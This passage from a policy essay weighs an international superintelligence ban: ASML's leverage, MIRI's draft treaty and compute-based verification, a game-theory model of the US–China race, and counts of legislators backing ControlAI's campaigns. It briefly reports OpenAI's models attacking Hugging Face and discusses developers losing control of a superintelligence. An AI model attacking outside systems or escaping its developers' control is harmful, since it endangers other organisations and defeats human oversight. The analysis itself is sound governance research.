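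Four things limit this leverage. It works slowly, because it affects only future chips, not the millions already in data centres. The machines contain American parts, including light sources from California, so the US government could retaliate against ASML. The Dutch cabinet opposes a ban. And ASML has a stake in the AI race, having invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and become its largest shareholder. Rose and Loeve report that Bruno Le Maire, a former French finance minister who now advises ASML, wants to unite European companies so that their technology can rival America's and China's. Mistral could still sell ordinary AI under a ban on superintelligence, but ASML's managers would be unlikely to volunteer to stop selling machines.

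The coalition would also be hard to assemble. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), scholars have not agreed on what a middle power is, and at least one critic disputes the idea of influencing AI through such countries. France has a leading developer to protect and Australia hopes to host American training runs, so the two would have different interests.

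### How inspectors would check

The most detailed design is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition, the scale of AI training would be limited, and some research would be prohibited. The institute assumes the parties will not trust one another, so much of the design concerns verification.

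Inspectors would begin with computing power because large training runs are difficult to hide. Take again the model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, twelve times the AI Act's threshold. A leading AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get around 40 per cent of that in practice. The run therefore takes

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 3.5 million days of work for a single chip. To finish in 100 days, a company needs some 35,000 chips, which together with their cooling draw about 50 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A site like that shows up in electricity records and satellite images. Few factories make the chips, so inspectors could also count them as they leave the production line and trace where they go.

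Inspectors who know where the chips are would still have to check how they are being used, because the same data centre can switch between answering customers' questions and training a forbidden model. Inspectors could require logs, then rerun a randomly chosen part of the recorded training to see whether the results match. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model needs far more traffic between them than serving customers does. Alfour and Leahy also wanted every data centre to have a stop button. One of them told the committee about asking an employee of a large technology company whether it could shut down all its servers. The employee said no, because nobody in the company knew where all of them were.

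| Step | How far governments can rely on it |
|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Well-established methods, including satellite images and power records |
| Count and trace new chips | Feasible with few manufacturers, but smugglers already evade export controls |
| Tell training from ordinary use | Researchers have proposed methods, and no treaty has tried them |
| Check a training record without exposing company secrets | No tested method at this scale |
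| Detect forbidden research | No reliable method beyond informants, interviews and espionage |

The last row matters more each year. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability annually, the run in the example would need about 34 chips after ten years, few enough to fit in a cabinet or two, and satellites could not detect them. MIRI's draft tries to address this by also prohibiting research that would make the agreement harder to verify. In effect, governments would forbid scientists to research ways to train AI with less computing power, but inspectors would find no physical trace of a new idea. MIRI thinks its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admits that progress in AI could weaken the plan and that the political will does not yet exist.

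### If the United States or China stayed out

MIRI's draft depends on both the United States and China, so it gives middle powers no plan if they refuse. President Trump has dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax. Critics of a moratorium cite the roadmap to superintelligence announced by Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba.

Whether the superpowers might change their minds depends on whether each would still want to race if the other held back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that they are in a trust dilemma, in which each side would most like both to hold back and races only because it expects the other to race. Many people instead assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper starts from the beliefs that tempt the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would bring a decisive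 military advantage and that states put survival first. It argues that if those beliefs are right, a rival about to lose everything might go to war first, and the winner of the race might lose control of its own system.

Some illustrative scores show the difference. The table gives one country's result, where higher is better.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
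| We race | 2 | 1 |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back scores 3*q* on average and racing scores 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, so holding back is better when *q* is more than one half. If racing alone scored 4 instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of *q*, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone scored only 1, because the winner would probably lose control, holding back would be better when *q* is more than one third.

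Even imperfect inspection is very valuable because it raises *q*. Governments' beliefs about whether they could control a superintelligence matter as much. A president who is confident of controlling one faces a prisoner's dilemma, and inspection cannot change that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but only if they take the risk of losing control seriously.

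If both superpowers kept racing, a middle-power coalition could delay them by restricting the chip supply but would struggle to do more. Some analysts would rather prepare for a continued race. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan for middle powers to secure access to American AI and keep their bargaining strength by building factories, robots and semiconductors. They would use that strength to ensure that an American superintelligence would refuse to crush them. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a scenario in which middle powers commit fully to one superpower in exchange for access and security. Both approaches are easier to start than a ban, but they fail completely if the superpower can't control the AI it builds.

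If only one superpower joined, it would have to trust that the coalition could restrain the other, and it would probably leave as soon as it doubted this. A treaty could avoid this problem by taking effect only once both had ratified it, but then either superpower could block an agreement that the middle powers had spent years on.

### Which objections apply to regulation too

Kokalari's objection is stronger against European regulation than against a worldwide ban. The AI Act imposes costs on companies in Europe that a competitor can avoid by selling elsewhere, but a ban that everyone obeyed would apply to the competitor too. The objection is also strong against a ban that only some countries observe. Lescure's suspicion applies to any rule that large companies help to write, especially licences and thresholds, which a treaty would probably also contain.

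Gomez's point counts mainly against prohibition, because a ban on something that does not exist has to rest on some forecast of what it would do. Legislators can justify incident reports, security standards and outside testing by what AI systems have already done, without mentioning extinction.

Enforcement is also a much bigger problem for a ban than for ordinary rules, which still do good when some people break them. If inspectors catch four violators in five, a rule on reporting break-ins still brings most break-ins to light. But if ten groups secretly try to build superintelligence and inspectors have the same four-in-five chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Campaigners can fairly answer that groups in hiding would have fewer chips and less money than OpenAI has now, so most would fail even without inspectors. That holds as long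 as superintelligence takes tens of thousands of chips, and nobody knows how long that will be.

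## How many signed, and whether the AI Act explains the difference

Dozens of Canadian legislators have endorsed a ban, while ControlAI listed a single supporter in the Bundestag. The AI Act might explain the difference, since German politicians can cite an existing AI law and Canadian politicians cannot. Doubts about whether a ban would work don't explain it, because they could stop a legislator in any country from signing. The size of the difference is hard to measure because the campaigns asked for different things and did not all count supporters in the same way.

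The shares below are of all seats, including vacant ones. The House of Lords has no fixed size, so the British total is an estimate.

| Parliament | Date of count | Text signed | Signers | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, both houses | Early June 2026 | ControlAI, ban | 33 with all Bloc MPs | 448 | 7.4% |
| Canada, both houses | Early June 2026 | ControlAI, ban | 12 without the Bloc | 448 | 2.7% |
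| Canada, both houses | 27 November 2026 | ControlAI, ban | More than 40 | 448 | About 9% |
| Australia, both houses | December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, ban | 1 named senator, at most 6 members | 226 | 0.4%, at most 2.7% |
| Germany, Bundestag | Late April 2026 | ControlAI, ban | 1 | 630 | 0.2% |
| European Parliament | December 2026 | Any text asking for a ban | None found | 720 | 0% |
| European Parliament | September 2025 | Red lines call, no ban | 2 | 720 | 0.3% |
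| UK, both houses | 5 May 2026 | ControlAI, binding regulation | 93 | About 1,400 | 6.6% |
| UK, both houses | 11 September 2026 | Letter asking for a ban | More than 70 | About 1,400 | 5% |

The zero for the European Parliament is a minimum. The Australian range is wide because PauseAI Australia named only David Pocock.

### One signature for a whole party

ControlAI counted 33 supporters when it launched its Canadian campaign in June. Its page listed 12 individuals and Martin Champoux's entry for the Bloc's MPs, but did not give the number of MPs. The Bloc won 22 seats in the 2025 election. One of the winners, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, had since become an independent and signed for himself, which leaves 21 if the party neither gained nor lost another seat. Adding the 12 individuals gives 33, so ControlAI almost certainly counted every Bloc MP as a supporter.

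The 7.4 per cent figure, which counts all 21 Bloc MPs, is better for predicting a vote, because Bloc MPs usually vote together. The 2.7 per cent figure, which counts only the 12 individuals, is a better guide to how persuasive the argument is, because the Bloc's signature is closer to one decision than to 21. Those 12 are 2.8 per cent of the legislators outside the Bloc.

The total has grown since. It would have been 36 with the three senators on AI Governance Tracker's list of 19 June. The latest figure, more than 40 public supporters, comes from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), published on 27 November by Samuel Buteau, who runs the Canadian campaign and writes as Ishual. If 21 of them are still Bloc MPs, at least 19 or 20 others have signed, about 4.5 per cent of the seats outside the party. That is a rise of more than half in under six months,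 though from a low base.

### The British figures

Britain has the longest-running campaign and the only one studied in detail. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares ControlAI's recruitment of British legislators with eight other campaigns, on subjects from climate change to the referendum on leaving the EU. For each campaign, it estimates how many politicians signed up per year, how many staff worked on Parliament, and what advantages the campaign had at the start, such as famous supporters or founders with political connections.

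ControlAI began writing to British politicians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signers. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, so some of the 32 may have lost their seats.

According to the study, ControlAI had reached about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians. That implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two houses at Westminster. The calculation seems to include the 32 devolved signers but exclude their legislatures from the total. The 93 signers at Westminster are about 6.6 per cent of its members, a little below the Canadian share if the Bloc is counted and more than twice that share if it is not.

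Among politicians who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5 per cent signed after a meeting. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings. If nearly all of these were with politicians who had not yet signed, they produced about 78 signatures. The remaining 47 or so came in other ways, such as by email or from people who had made up their minds before the meeting. The rate also covers only politicians who agreed to meet. They were probably more open to the idea than those who ignored an invitation to discuss extinction, so ControlAI could not expect half of the rest to sign if it met them too.

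lgonza and the co-author calculate that ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year, or 31 for each of the roughly three staff who worked on Parliament. They conclude that this was more per staff member than Zero Hour achieved, the climate campaign they consider most similar. Their own figures leave that open. Zero Hour signed up 246 politicians in about five and a half years with one or two parliamentary staff, which is between 22 and 45 per person per year. The comparison also leaves out the rest of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees, whose videos and press work may have made politicians more willing to take a meeting.

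Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff. They declare this as a potential conflict of interest and say they published the work openly so that others could criticise it. ControlAI supplied much of the data and was able to comment on a draft, and the study ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. This casts little doubt on the number of signers, because their names are public. But outsiders can't check the conversion rate without ControlAI's records of who attended each meeting and who then declined.

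A similar calculation for Canada gives a much lower rate. ControlAI had briefed more than 120 legislators there in just over nine months, and 12 from outside the Bloc had signed by the launch. Even if all 21 Bloc MPs were among those briefed, those 12 would be about 12 per cent of the remaining legislators briefed. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since many of the Canadian briefings took place months before there was a public statement to sign, and the Canadian text asks for more.

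More than half of ControlAI's Canadian supporters at the launch belonged to the Bloc, so a bad election for the party, or a change of mind by its leaders, could remove many of them at once. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the study's comparisons, recruits within a single British party and went from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

### The case for the AI Act explanation

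Canada and Britain, which have the most signers, have no general AI law. A Canadian legislator who heard ControlAI's case could not reply that a regulator was already dealing with the most capable models.

British politicians are asked to call for an AI law that the country doesn't yet have, so a politician can sign simply to hold ministers to their promise to introduce it.

The 12 MEPs in 2023 and the German government in 2025 cited the AI Act in response to calls for a halt, but neither reply was a legislator's answer to a request for a ban on superintelligence. No member of the Bundestag or the European Parliament appears to have publicly rejected such a ban on the grounds that the Act made it unnecessary. Rejections of that kind would be the most useful evidence that the Act explains the difference in how many legislators signed.

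The Act could also reduce signatures even if German legislators worry about superintelligence as much as British ones do. ControlAI's British text would make little sense in Germany, because the EU already has binding rules for the most powerful models. Campaigners there therefore cannot begin with a modest request for regulation and must ask for a ban, which fewer legislators may support.

### The case against it

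Australia had no general AI law when PauseAI Australia asked for signatures, and it has few signers. Whether it contradicts the theory that legislators sign more readily where there is no law depends on how many of the unnamed politicians sit in the federal parliament. If only Pocock sits there, the Australian share is 0.4 per cent, much closer to Germany's than to Canada's. If all the reported signers do, the share is between 2.2 and 2.7 per cent, nearly as high as Canada's without the Bloc, and Australia would fit the theory. PauseAI Australia could settle the matter by publishing five names.

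A better counterexample is the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. The statement committed signers to no policy, yet lgonza found only one sitting legislator worldwide who had signed it, the American congressman Ted Lieu. The absence of a law was therefore not enough to make legislators sign. However, the centre aimed the statement at experts and probably never asked most legislators to sign it.

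Some politicians have also signed despite the Act. Matthias David Mieves endorsed a ban in a country where the Act applies, and Brando Benifei, who helped to write it, signed the call for red lines. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they show that a legislator can support the Act and still want more. lgonza notes that the Act does not directly address extinction risk, and a campaigner could make the same point to any MEP who cited the Act.

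### Staff time

Except in Canada, few legislators in the countries compared here had met anyone who asked them to support a ban. In Canada, Ishual had personally briefed more than 135 legislators by late November, each for at least half an hour. They included more than 100 MPs and more than 20 senators, and made up nearly a third of the two houses' members at the time. He met some more than once, and gave more than 200 briefings in all.

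Lobbying records show that signatures closely followed contact. Lobbied, a website that lists lobbyists' communications with officials, has 114 entries for Samuel Buteau in the year to July 2026, many covering several people. Nine of the 12 individuals who had signed by the launch appear in the entries from February to May. Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault each appear twice. Paulette Senior appears on 4 June and was on the list of supporters by 19 June.

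At least 40 others outside the Bloc appear in the same months but had not signed by the launch. One is Abdelhaq Sari, the Liberal who had asked in committee exactly what the witnesses would halt. Buteau contacted him in both February and March. So not everyone who was briefed signed, but very few of the Canadian signers seem to have signed without a briefing.

The difference between the British and Canadian totals also roughly matches the difference in staff time. In Britain, about three people produced 125 signers in 16 months, or 31 per person per year. Buteau held his first meeting in July 2025 and had been working for about 16 months by late November. The 40 Canadian signers in that time come to about 30 a year, or 14 or 15 without the Bloc. Colleagues gave him some help, so the true Canadian figures per person are a little lower.

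In Australia, volunteers did the campaigning. In April 2026 they emailed every Liberal MP and senator about the extinction risk, and sent their subscribers a newsletter on how to get MPs to sign the statement. Emails are less effective than meetings, at least in Britain, where ControlAI's subscribers sent more than 10,000 and lgonza estimates that these alone produced 5 to 10 signers. By that standard, getting five Australian signers from some emails and a town hall was a good result.

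It is much less clear how hard anyone has tried in the EU. Gabriel Alfour told the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025 that ControlAI had engaged lawmakers there, but Germany is the only EU country that the group names in its later totals. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* sets out a plan to establish a presence in every G7 country. The G7 includes only three of the 27 EU member states (Germany, France and Italy) and does not include Australia. Legislators in countries such as Sweden and Poland may never have been asked to sign.

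By the summer of 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. About 160 of them were British, if each meeting was with a different person. At least 120 were Canadian, and 18 were members of the US Congress at the last count. That leaves up to about 100 for Germany, but this remainder must also include recent briefings in the other three countries, and perhaps meetings with congressional staff. The number of German lawmakers briefed could be anything from a handful to several dozen.

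### Wording, party discipline and timing

Britain also offers a rough test of whether calling for a ban deters people from signing. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter supporting Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter also asked the government to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

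More than 70 people signed the letter, about three-quarters as many as the 93 who had signed the milder statement at Westminster by May. The two groups may not be the same people, and ControlAI had four more months to find signers for the letter. Still, a drop of about a quarter is too small for stronger wording alone to explain the difference between the British share of 6.6 per cent and the German share of 0.2 per cent. Wording explains even less of the difference between Canada and Germany, because ControlAI used nearly the same text in both countries.

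Party discipline probably raised the Canadian total, since some Bloc MPs might not have signed individually, and it may have lowered the Australian one. The governing Labor Party expects its members to follow caucus decisions, and it suspended Senator Fatima Payman in 2024 after she voted against the party on Palestinian statehood. Although signing is not a vote, a Labor backbencher who signed would have contradicted a minister who had just declined to advocate a treaty. Pocock, as an independent, did not face this constraint. Canada's three Liberal signers had an easier choice than Labor members because their government had not taken a position on a ban when they signed.

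Party discipline doesn't explain much of the British result. About 46 of the British signers were MPs, roughly 7 per cent of the Commons, and their parties control members' votes quite firmly. Party managers generally care less about a statement on an unfamiliar subject than about a vote, which may be why so many backbenchers felt free to sign.

The counts were also taken at different times, though this does little to explain why Canada was so far ahead of Germany. The Australian count dates from December 2025 and the German one from April 2026, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and before the September warnings, which according to Karadeglija set off a heated global debate within a week. A German legislator who ignored ControlAI's email in March might well have answered it in October. But Canada already had 33 supporters in June, which was also before these events.

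Staff time explains the known figures better than the AI Act does. It accounts for the high totals in Britain and Canada, the modest total in Australia and the single American signer in 2023. The Act helps explain the British and Canadian totals, but fits the Australian one on at most one reading. Neither explanation has been properly tested in the EU, where the number of people who heard the request is unknown.

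### Comparisons that could settle it

The most useful missing number is how many members of the Bundestag ControlAI has briefed. Suppose German legislators respond like Canadians outside the Bloc, and one in ten signs after a briefing. If ControlAI had briefed 20 of them, the chance of getting one signer or none would be about 39 per cent, so Mieves's lone signature would be unremarkable. If it had briefed 50, the chance would be about 3 per cent, and the low count in Germany would need explaining. The reason could be the AI Act, coalition discipline or a less effective briefer.

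A campaign could separate the Act's effect from most of these by working in two similar countries at the same time. Switzerland and Austria would be a good pair because they share a language and have close economic ties, but Austria is subject to the AI Act, while Switzerland is outside the EU and has no general AI law. The same staff would brief similar numbers of backbenchers in both parliaments, ask them to sign the same text in the same months, and record every refusal. If Austrians signed as often as the Swiss, the Act could hardly be the reason for the low European numbers.

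Australia will soon allow a before-and-after comparison. Anthony Albanese has announced a law for frontier AI companies, and campaigners could ask comparable groups of federal legislators to sign before and after it passes. If far fewer signed afterwards, that would suggest that having a law makes legislators less willing to support a ban. Campaigners would have to account for other changes between the two rounds, since another serious incident could increase support and offset the law's effect.

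The explanation would be easier to test inside the Bundestag. ControlAI could randomly divide the members who agree to a meeting into two groups and give both the usual briefing. With one group, its staff would also explain what the AI Act doesn't cover, such as a model that a company trains in California and keeps for its own use. If German legislators are holding back because they trust the Act, more of that group should sign than of the other.
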